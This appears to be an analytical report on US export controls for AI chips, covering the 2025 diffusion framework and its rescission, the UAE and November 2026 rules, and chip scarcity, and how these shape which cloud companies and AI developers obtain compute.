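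The departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy all had to approve an application. Patel and colleagues counted 19 requirements. Applicants had to vet staff, protect chips from theft in transit, report their inventory to BIS twice a year, and show that they did not depend on embargoed countries for advanced chips or important networking equipment. They also had to limit how fast data could leave any system that held a model's weights, which would make the model harder to steal. Patel and colleagues nevertheless expected the process to be easy for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta.

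Under the framework, companies from outside the allied group also could not freely use controlled chips to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP or the amount used to train the largest open-weight model, whichever was higher. For an Indian company hoping to reach the frontier, this limit might have been a more serious obstacle than the quota.

### How one cluster could fill a country's quota

The quota of 49,901 H100 equivalents, or 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), allowed relatively few of the newest chips. Nvidia's GB300, due late in 2025, has a TPP of about 60,000, so each one counted as nearly four H100s, and the quota covered 13,166 GB300s. Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of that size would cost around $1 billion.

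One such cluster in 2025 would have left everyone else in the country with only small orders until 2028. The exemption for small orders would also have shrunk, to fewer than 500 GB300s a year.

Chips that went to a validated end user did not count against the quota. For example, an American cloud company with universal status that owned 2 million H100 equivalents worldwide could have installed 140,000 in Malaysia under the 7 per cent limit. That is nearly three times the quota that all companies without validated status had to share. A Malaysian cloud company relying on small orders could have bought about 5,100 over the three years.

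The framework opened universal status to allied companies of every size, but the status was worth much more to the largest ones because it limited the chips a company could place in each middle-group country to 7 per cent of its total. For a company with 24,000 chips, that share is about 1,700, the number any customer could buy in a year without the status. An American neocloud with 20,000 chips would have had to meet the 19 requirements to be allowed 1,400 in each country. For a company with 713,000 chips, the share equals a country's entire quota.

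### The capture verdict and who would have escaped

Patel and colleagues concluded that the framework "was effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". They argued that it would shift chips bound for middle-group countries to American hyperscalers, or bring the demand back to the United States, with perhaps little change in the total. Local cloud companies and the owners of half-built data centres would lose most. In Malaysia alone, they counted about 3 gigawatts of capacity under construction, as much as Meta had used worldwide to serve its traffic in early 2024.

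They then qualified the verdict, saying that most of the largest neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and G42, would be "unaffected" because they would keep growing in allied countries and get licences elsewhere. This is convincing for CoreWeave, which is American, and Nebius, which is Dutch, since both could expand freely among the allies. But G42 is from the United Arab Emirates, a middle-group country, so it would have needed officials to grant it national status both at home and in each allied country where it wanted a large cluster.

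With that qualification, the charge is narrower than "regulatory capture" suggests. The framework would have strengthened hyperscalers against local competitors in the middle group of countries, but would have done little to protect them from neoclouds in the United States, where most of the industry's capacity was. Even abroad, national status gave a favoured local company room to grow, while smaller local companies without their government's backing had the most to lose.

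The verdict also covers only who would gain from the rule, not who wrote it. Microsoft, supposedly the chief winner, did not defend the rule for long. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to ease the limits on middle-group countries because he feared they would push those countries towards Chinese suppliers. A large cloud company could gain ground on local rivals in Malaysia under the rule and still prefer a larger Malaysian market with more competitors.

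### Oracle's complaint

Oracle was one of the framework's loudest corporate critics. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, wrote on the company's blog in January 2025 that the plan would shrink the world chip market for American firms by 80 per cent and hand it to China. He also objected that the government was imposing strict rules on commercial cloud computing, a business it had mostly left alone.

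The 80 per cent figure is hard to believe. SemiAnalysis tracks individual data centres, and most of the AI capacity it found built or under construction was in allied countries, mainly the United States, where American companies could buy unlimited chips. Patel and colleagues also rejected the argument that Huawei would fill the gap abroad. Glueck's point about cloud regulation is stronger. The framework required cloud companies to know enough about their largest customers' work to be sure those customers weren't training frontier models for China. Patel and colleagues thought this would effectively outlaw confidential computing for such customers.

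Oracle's opposition is puzzling because it could probably have obtained universal status. It is an American company that already held sensitive government contracts, and it could presumably have met the security requirements as well as its larger competitors could. If the framework protected established American cloud companies, Oracle should have benefited.

The location limits are a likely explanation. In October 2024 Oracle had announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia. If a fifth of that went on chips, at roughly $1 billion for a country's quota, Oracle would have installed about 65,000 H100 equivalents there. To stay within 7 per cent, it would have needed more than 900,000 worldwide. Microsoft could fit a project of that size within the limit more easily because it had more chips worldwide. The estimate is rough, since the plan covered many years and chip prices were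 falling, but it shows how a company could qualify for the privilege and still lose from it.

Oracle's case also fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, because a company growing fastest in the countries under quota would have lost more business than it won from local rivals.

### Why officials preferred operators they could inspect

BIS (2025) said the framework was meant to "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". The practical worry was that chips reached China despite the controls. Resellers bought H100s in unrestricted countries and sent them there, and cloud companies in China offered them for rent. Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could also legally rent chips in data centres outside China.

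A large cloud company is easier to hold responsible than a reseller because it runs the chips itself after delivery, keeps records of them, and has much to lose if the government withdraws its approval. Patel and colleagues say many officials believed that compute would decide the balance of power between the United States and China. Those officials also had a reason to keep most of it at home. The 50 per cent limit served that purpose, and it both helped and restricted Microsoft.

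These reasons justify security requirements better than the nationality test. A Malaysian company could not apply for universal status, however well it guarded its chips. The exemption for small orders also weakened the case, because smugglers could keep buying small quantities through shell companies, though they would leave more of a paper trail. The framework would therefore have been hardest on honest, medium-sized local companies that needed more than 1,699 chips a year and lacked the backing of a government agreement.

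### From non-enforcement to rescission

The framework took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, or January 2026 for some provisions, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the framework, tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). Its stated reasons included damage to relations with dozens of countries that the framework had downgraded to "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks.

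The framework remained in the regulations for the next 18 months while BIS enforced the older rules for about 40 countries. The law firm Pillsbury reported that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the press release suspending the framework was itself a rule. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement and would concentrate on new rules instead.

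The November 2026 rule on remote access finally removed the country groups, the small-order exemption and the validated status for data centres. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the framework "has never been enforced". That is true of the quotas and universal status, but BIS did rely on one surviving part, the worldwide licence requirement. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that BIS used this requirement to keep controlling AI chips in the United Arab Emirates when, in July 2026, it took the country off the older list of those needing licences.

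### Named companies in the Emirates

That July rule, BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), comes closer to naming incumbents than the framework did. It lists the organisations that may receive advanced chips in the country without a licence. Covington names eight American companies on the list: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. CoreWeave and Anthropic are not among them. Oracle, which had opposed the framework, now has the kind of privilege that the framework's critics said it would give to others.

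The list includes the UAE government, G42 and G42's affiliate Core42. But the two companies' permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. Patel and colleagues were therefore partly right about G42, since officials did let it have chips, but only for nine months on its present terms.

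Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Officials judge each request on its merits, including the applicant's compliance record. Considering that record is reasonable, but it favours companies that already have one, much as familiarity with the FDA once helped large drug companies get faster approvals.

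A company that isn't on the list needs a licence, and officials start from a presumption of approval. Being left out therefore mostly means delay and uncertainty. The delay could still decide who wins customers in a country that plans a 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centres. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for other countries in the Gulf and beyond. If it does, who gets onto these lists will matter much more.

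### What the November 2026 rule does

The November 2026 rule contains two controls that affect cloud companies differently. One covers data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies from China or another embargoed country, and the other covers five countries where officials fear chips will be diverted to China.

The data centre control responds to a chip rental trade that grew under the older rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but seemed free to rent them, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips in the world. The control's limit of about 750 H100s, or 12 million TPP, is less than half of what the 2025 framework would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence.

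WilmerHale found no exception to this control for data centres that American companies run, so Amazon needs a licence in the same circumstances as a Malaysian competitor. The control may even be harder on large companies, because BIS adds together sites that share work over a network. An operator that rents 100 H100s to Chinese companies at each of ten linked sites exceeds the limit with a total of 1,000, while a competitor with a single site can rent them 700 and stay under it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with many sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

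Small operators are at a disadvantage in checking customers. A data centre must find out whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. It must also find out whom those customers are working for, because the control covers a customer from elsewhere that is training a model for a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre can't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Chip sellers will therefore prefer data centres with good records, and hyperscalers already employ people to keep such records. Compute used only for recommending products or content is exempt, provided the exporter reports it.

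BIS also says that an October 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls some of these claims about past deployments contestable. If the claims hold up, the most exposed operators are those that built data centres mainly for Chinese tenants, many of them in Southeast Asia. American hyperscalers are less exposed because they have a much wider range of customers.

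The rule was contentious within the government. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale took the wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The hyperscalers may have influenced this process, but it would be odd for them to ask for a rule that restricts their own Chinese business.

### Does the five-country exception restore the old privilege?

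Under the published text, the five-country control exempts American companies, including those whose ultimate parent is in the United States. The supplier must report monthly under a new section of the regulations, which A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) identifies as § 743.10.

| | Universal status (January 2025) | UAE list (July 2026) | Five-country exception (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
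| Who benefits | Approved companies from the US and 18 allies | Eight named US companies, the UAE government, and G42 and Core42 until April 2027 | Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US |
| Where | Most countries outside the allied group | United Arab Emirates | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| Main conditions | Location limits, security duties, reports twice a year | Every end user must also be on the list | Monthly reports by the supplier |
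| What other companies face | Small orders, a country quota or national status | A licence, with approval presumed | A licence |
| Enforced | Never | Since July 2026 | Since November 2026 |

The new exception is broader than universal status in one way and narrower in another. Every American company gets it automatically, without having to apply to four departments, and with no limit tied to how many chips it already has. A neocloud that owns 20,000 chips can install 5,000 of them in Malaysia. Under universal status, it would have needed about 71,000 chips worldwide to do that.

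European and Japanese companies, however, are worse off than under the Biden plan, which let them apply for universal status. The November exception excludes them and protects American companies as a group more openly than the old status did, though it applies in five countries instead of most of the world.

How officials handle the licences also matters. Unlike the 2025 quota, the November rule sets no absolute limit on local companies. A Malaysian company that gets a licence in a month will lose little, but one that waits a year may lose customers to an American competitor. BIS has had too little time to build a record on these applications.

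An ambiguity about tenants could shrink the disadvantage further. A&O Shearman and Morrison Foerster both describe the exception as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", meaning the companies that receive the chips abroad or the companies that use them. If an American end user is enough, a Malaysian company could buy chips without a licence for a data centre that it rents to an American tenant. If the company receiving the chips must also be American, the Malaysian company could supply the land, building and power, but someone else would own the chips. The UAE rule explicitly requires both the consignee and the end user to be on its list.

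The November rule restores the preference for American companies but not the one for the largest of them. The UAE list does more for the largest, because it names them and omits CoreWeave. Some American bills would go further by giving domestic buyers priority for chips, a different kind of preference because it affects customers in every country.

### What an unenforced rule can show

The arithmetic of the quota and the 7 per cent limit is enough to establish, without any market data, that the 2025 framework would have imposed uneven burdens. The number of companies that would have given up can't be calculated the same way, because no company received universal status and no country ran out of quota.

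The framework might have changed companies' plans, because for four months they expected to have to comply with it. Shipments after 13 January 2025 would have counted against the quotas once enforcement began. Patel and colleagues pointed out that a company unsure of getting approved status therefore risked using up its allowance while it waited for a decision. But the Trump administration took office a week after the framework appeared, and many companies may have guessed that the rules wouldn't last. To check whether plans changed, a researcher could look for projects in Malaysia or India that companies postponed or sold to a hyperscaler in spring 2025.

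The framework's rescission is evidence against the strongest version of the capture theory. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google had controlled the regulator, they should have been able to keep a rule worth so much to them. But they might have had influence with one administration and lost it under the next, or, like Oracle, they might never have wanted the quotas. The rescission shows at least that a privilege written into an export rule can disappear within months, so it is a poor basis for a lasting lead. That could encourage investors to back a rival in Malaysia, though uncertainty about the rules can also discourage investment.

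The November rule is a better test because it is in force and doesn't apply everywhere. Malaysia and India were both in the middle group in 2025, but chips going to companies from outside the United States now need licences only in Malaysia. If American companies' share of new AI data centres rises faster in Malaysia than in India over the next two or three years, the exception for American companies is a plausible cause. But the comparison could mislead, because officials chose Malaysia on the belief that chips were leaking from it to China, and the data centre control will drive away Chinese tenants there whoever owns the buildings. Local companies could therefore lose market share even if the exception had no effect.

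## Who gets scarce AI chips

In late 2026, suppliers can't fill every order for AI chips, so a chip that a rule keeps from one customer can go to another. Export controls can therefore affect buyers at home, which they wouldn't if everyone could buy as many chips as they wanted. Whether this helps incumbents depends on how suppliers ration chips.

### What runs short

TSMC makes most leading AI processors on silicon wafers. In a step called advanced packaging, a manufacturer then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast version of the memory in ordinary computers. The buyer needs a data centre with enough electricity to run the finished chips. The scarcest input limits how many chips can be put to use. If there are enough wafers and packaging for 120 chips but only enough memory for 100, Nvidia can sell 100.

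Memory is in especially short supply in late 2026. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, the main type of memory, and data centres will take roughly 70 per cent of it this year, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same wafers as ordinary DRAM and sells for about 30 per cent more, so manufacturers have switched production to it.

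Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary widely. SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030, while the head of the computer maker Acer thinks prices for ordinary memory will start to fall in late 2027. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell 2026) also raises the risk of later overcapacity, which would hurt buyers who had signed long contracts at today's prices.

Memory makers increasingly sell to customers who commit early. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes contracts of up to five years, with 25 to 30 per cent of the price paid in advance. On those terms, a start-up that needed $400 million of memory for its own AI chip would have to pay $100 million to $120 million before it had anything to sell. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and the company attributed the latest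 increase mainly to multi-year memory deals (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026)).

Reports differ on how much memory is still unsold. Hindustan Times reports that SK Hynix has sold out through 2029, but Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) says long-term deals cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Smaller buyers may not get enough memory even with a contract. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, said his firm had contracts but couldn't get the volume it needed, so it bought memory on the open market, where prices run 30 to 50 per cent higher (Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* (2026)).

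Nvidia also uses its own judgement in allocating chips. In February 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company tried to allocate them fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. The readiness test favours customers that have secured electricity, whether they are hyperscalers or neoclouds with good sites.

### Who owns the chips

*AI Chip Owners*, by the independent research institute Epoch AI, estimates which companies own the world's AI chips, counting rented chips as their owners'. It puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter also reports a rise, but from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds, so the level is uncertain by a few points.

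Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that is TPUs, chips it designs itself (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*). Nvidia doesn't decide who gets TPUs. Excluding them, the five companies own nearer 64 per cent of the compute. Amazon also makes many of its own chips, while Meta and Microsoft make far fewer, according to Epoch AI. A hyperscaler with its own chips depends less on Nvidia and can bargain harder. But its chips still need wafers, packaging and memory, so they don't relieve the shortage of those inputs for anyone else.

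Nvidia's sales show a less steady trend than Epoch's ownership figures. Nvidia divides its data centre revenue between hyperscalers and all other customers, including neoclouds and industrial companies.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other buyers | Other buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 52% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31% |
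| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

Sales to other buyers nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, but they grew from an unusually weak quarter, and their share of sales is still below its level in early 2024. The shares also depend on who counts as a hyperscaler. Nvidia first reported that other buyers took half of sales in the quarter to April 2026. It then reclassified about $5 billion of that quarter's revenue, which cut their share to 43 per cent.

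Nvidia's filings also list its largest direct customers, but the list is a poor guide to who gets the chips because a direct customer may be a company that assembles servers for many others. Three customers accounted for 14, 11 and 11 per cent of revenue in the latest quarter, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). In the quarter to July 2025, two customers together accounted for 39 per cent (Fortune, 2025).

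### Why Nvidia backs smaller clouds

Nvidia first helped smaller cloud companies (neoclouds) mainly by giving them access to new chips, to reduce its own dependence on hyperscalers. It now also helps them borrow. In the arrangement Fortune (2026) describes, Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum part of a neocloud's capacity, which reassures banks, and takes a cut of the rental income above that level. Its commitments to neoclouds were $32 billion in October, down from $36 billion a quarter earlier.

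The analyst Daniel Newman sees this as an attempt to build up large customers that won't develop their own chips (Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*). SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia's neocloud partners are on course to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. The partners include local companies such as Yotta in India and YTL in Malaysia.

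Nvidia deliberately spreads supply among cloud companies but does much less to spread it among AI developers. Its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, of which as much as $105 billion relates to one data centre complex in Ohio, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). SB Energy is developing the site, and OpenAI will lease the buildings for 20 years. Nvidia has paid nothing on its guarantees so far, and those for Ohio will take effect only as each building opens, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year. If OpenAI keeps up its payments, they may never cost Nvidia anything. Even so, nearly 90 per cent of Nvidia's possible guarantee payments support one of the leading developers.

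A neocloud's chips can also end up serving a hyperscaler. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, and Meta rents from CoreWeave. Control over the use of compute is therefore probably more concentrated than its ownership. Even if ten more companies rented out chips, a start-up might find that OpenAI or Microsoft had reserved most of their capacity.

### Laboratories that cloud companies finance

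Apart from SpaceXAI, the leading independent developers own few of the chips they use. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

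They found that the cloud companies received equity or shares of revenue, along with some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers agreed to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services, so much of each investment returned to the investor as sales. The partners also shared discounted compute, technical knowledge and confidential business information.

The staff raised concerns that the partnerships could leave other developers short of compute and engineers, make it harder for the partners to switch cloud companies, and give those cloud companies sensitive information their rivals lacked. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law or measure how many chips other developers had lost. But their findings explain how a developer can get scarce chips without being the highest bidder, because a cloud company that owns part of a developer profits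 from both the rent it collects and the value of its shares.

These ties have since loosened for the leading developers. OpenAI, for example, now uses several suppliers. A smaller laboratory has fewer options and can sell a stake to a cloud company, find a backer such as Nvidia, or wait for chips.

### What happens to chips that a rule frees

Export controls aren't needed to explain any of this, and it is harder to say what they add. Suppose suppliers can make 100 chips this year whatever the price, and 60 go to hyperscalers, 30 to other buyers outside China and 10 to Chinese companies. A ban on sales to China would leave those 10 chips for buyers outside China.

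| Who gets the ten chips | Hyperscalers | Other buyers outside China | Hyperscalers' share outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Everyone, in proportion to past purchases | 66.7 | 33.3 | 67% |
| Hyperscalers, because they prepay | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Neoclouds, because Nvidia favours them | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Nobody, because the chips suit only China | 60 | 30 | 67% |

A ban on exporting AI chips to China never leaves smaller buyers elsewhere with fewer chips than before. It strengthens hyperscalers relative to those buyers only if hyperscalers get a larger share of the chips freed by the ban than of other chips.

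Nvidia's recent growth gives a rough idea of where additional chips go, but the answer depends on the period. Other buyers accounted for 56 per cent of the growth in data centre sales over the year to October 2026, compared with 44 per cent of current sales. They accounted for only 39 per cent of the growth in the latest quarter. A ban would therefore spread ownership slightly if additional chips followed the yearly pattern, but concentrate it slightly if they followed the quarterly one.

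Supply is also fixed only for a while. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in price makes suppliers produce *s* per cent more and makes buyers outside China purchase *d* per cent less. If China is a small part of the market and prices adjust freely, a ban on sales there frees this fraction of the banned quantity for other buyers:

*d* / (*d* + *s*)

If *s* is zero, they get all of it. If *s* and *d* are both 0.5, they get half, and manufacturers cut production by the rest. *s* is probably close to zero now because memory makers can't add much capacity before 2028. It will be higher over several years, since Nvidia would have less reason to reserve future capacity if it expected fewer sales.

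An export control can also come too late to increase supply at home. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly because it had little other use for its H20 stock and the supplies it had ordered. Neither American start-ups nor American hyperscalers got those chips. A control has more effect on domestic supply when manufacturers learn of it early enough to use the wafers and memory for something else.

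### First refusal for American buyers

Some American politicians have tried to direct the freed chips to domestic buyers by law. The GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren promoted in 2025, would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chip makers would also have had to certify that the export would not lengthen the wait for American buyers or give the foreign customer better terms.

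Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic supported the proposal. Nvidia opposed it, saying it never deprived American customers to supply other countries, and the White House urged Congress to reject it. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final bill in December left it out.

Nvidia's objection was reasonable for a product like the H20, which few American customers wanted, but it is less convincing for chips that use the same scarce memory as the products Americans are waiting for. During a shortage, the promise not to lengthen the wait would have worked almost like a ban, because some American customer nearly always has an unfilled order. Large buyers could have kept this near-ban in place by continuing to order more chips than Nvidia could deliver.

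The bill didn't reserve chips for small American companies. If Nvidia offered 10,000 chips to the domestic market, a hyperscaler could take them all, and a start-up that needed 500 would depend on Nvidia filling its order first. The Senate's text also eased licensing for trusted American companies that sent chips to their own data centres abroad, much as universal status would have done under the 2025 framework. That provision would have most helped companies with many foreign data centres.

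The pattern of support for the bill fits the theory of raising rivals' costs quite well. Microsoft and Amazon would have gained higher priority for chips at almost no cost, while the burden would have fallen on Nvidia and its Chinese customers. Anthropic rents its compute and competes with Chinese developers, so it had a commercial reason to support the bill as well as its stated concern about national security. A small American laboratory might have supported it too, since even a small chance of getting more chips is better than none.

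By late 2026, chip bills were focusing on China's access to chips. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to attach several of these bills to the 2027 defence bill, including an updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

### The conditions on the H200

Part of the "Americans first" idea survived in the licensing rules. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more capable chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. To protect American buyers, a BIS rule the following month required exporters to certify that the United States had enough of the chip, that sales to China would not delay American orders, and that they would not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American customers. The rule also capped shipments of a product to China at half the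 volume shipped to customers in the United States.

These conditions limit how much China can buy, but they do not guarantee chips to any particular American company. If a hyperscaler orders another 100,000 H200s, the limit on Chinese purchases rises by 50,000, and a start-up still waiting for chips gains nothing from either sale. Nvidia also knows far more about its orders than the officials who check its certificate. The foundry condition addressed the manufacture of processors, but memory has since become the tighter constraint.

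Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. If all 880,000 had been H200s, the limit would have required at least 1.76 million in American shipments.

That figure also suggests how much compute a ban might free. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and each of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has 288. The memory for 880,000 H200s would therefore supply about 430,000 B300s, provided the manufacturer had enough processors and packaging. Each B300 is equivalent to nearly four H100s, so they would add about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026, so the freed supply would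 have added at most 11 per cent. The percentage would be smaller today because the total has grown.

### A bigger lead, or chips in a different country

Some people argue that supply controls amplify an existing lead because a developer with more chips can train better models, earn more from them and reserve more chips for the following year. Controls also weaken Chinese developers, which make many of the strongest open-weight models and so put pressure on the prices American leaders can charge. On this view, the leaders gain even if hyperscalers and start-ups in the United States receive equal shares of the freed chips.

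The opposing argument is that controls mainly change where chips are. A Chinese company that can't buy chips may rent them in Malaysia, a practice the November 2026 remote-access rule is meant to restrict. Chips withheld from a Malaysian cloud company may go to an American neocloud rather than to Google. According to Nvidia, the share of its revenue from customers with headquarters outside the United States fell from 48 per cent in its 2024 financial year to 31 per cent in 2026. Export controls could have contributed, but Nvidia attributes the shift to stronger American demand. Hyperscalers also came to account for a larger share of Nvidia's sales during part of that period, though no rule reserved chips for them.

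Export controls probably protect the leading American developers mainly by holding back Chinese challengers, and the extra chips at home are a small part of the effect. If the chips freed by the controls gave every developer outside China 11 per cent more compute, the American leaders and their American followers would all be about four weeks ahead of where they would otherwise have been, assuming training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate. Losing 880,000 chips would matter far more to Chinese developers.

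### Data that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be Nvidia's order book, if it showed when each customer ordered, how many chips it wanted, what it prepaid, and when Nvidia promised and delivered them. Researchers could then look at the weeks after Nvidia stopped H200 shipments to China. The control amplified the leaders' advantage at home if hyperscalers' new orders moved ahead of older ones from small American companies, but not if waiting times fell equally for buyers of every size. Researchers would also need production records to check that Nvidia reused the memory and wafers.

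Delivery records alone would miss chips that a neocloud rents to a leading developer. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, as well as who owns it (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The same estimates for the next ten or twenty developers would show whether challengers gain compute when chip supply moves. Epoch's ownership data does not include chip locations, but Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are. The resulting records could show how many chips went to American data centres and how many merely went to another country.

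## Whether new developers have reached the frontier since 2023

A newcomer must both obtain chips and use them to train a model that competes with the leaders'. Several companies founded in 2023 have come close, by very different routes, and others gave up.

### What counts as entry

Here an entrant is a company, either founded in 2023 or later or established but new to frontier models, whose best model scored at least three-quarters as high as the leader's on the Artificial Analysis index on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, so an entrant needed 43.5. The three-quarters threshold is arbitrary, and the result is sensitive to it.

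| Developer | Founded | Main source of money | Compute | Score, 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2023 | More than $30 billion from investors and lenders | Its own data centres in Memphis | 50 at most |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Largely its own chips | 32 |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Venture capital, with Alibaba a leading backer | Partly rented from Alibaba | 46 |
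| Mistral | 2023 | Venture capital, and €1.7 billion in a 2025 round led by ASML | Rented, with its own data centre under construction | 50 at most |
| Xiaomi | 2010 (first large model in 2025) | Sales of phones, cars and appliances | Little disclosed | 32 at most |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | $2 billion in a 2025 round led by Nvidia | Rented | 50 at most |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | $2 billion in a 2025 round led by Andreessen Horowitz | Rented | 50 at most |

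"At most" marks developers whose scores are not in the October announcement. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, the highest of any model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI, and no model with downloadable weights scored above 32.

Moonshot is the only company in the table that certainly qualified, and it did so for less than two weeks. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*. That raised the threshold to about 49, above the 46 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored.

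The measured gap depends on the choice of test as much as on the date. On the previous version of the same index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points, compared with 12 on the new version. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on, make up 60 per cent of the new version's weight. The new version is also harder, which spreads the scores out.

Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, shows a much smaller gap. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Moonshot's older Kimi K3 at 1,488 points in the ranking for the week to 22 November, against 1,527 for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. A 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. A customer would hardly notice the difference in many everyday uses, but might notice it on a hard scientific task.

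Part of the gap on the harder index reflects how much compute a developer uses for each answer. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, with the lowest costing a tenth as much per task. A shortage of chips limits a challenger's training, and the challenger may also struggle to offer the highest setting even if its model is good.

### xAI: buying a place at the front

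Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, scored 147.3, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.

xAI reached this position in 28 months by spending a great deal very fast. It raised about $12 billion in 2024. By its own account, it installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, then doubled the number in another 92. Connecting a site that size to the grid usually takes much longer, so xAI brought in gas turbines, which led to a dispute with local campaigners over pollution permits. Nvidia favours customers whose data centres are ready, so building quickly probably helped xAI's place in the queue as well. So did its owner's other businesses. CNBC reported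 in 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to supply X, his social network, and xAI ahead of Tesla, his car company.

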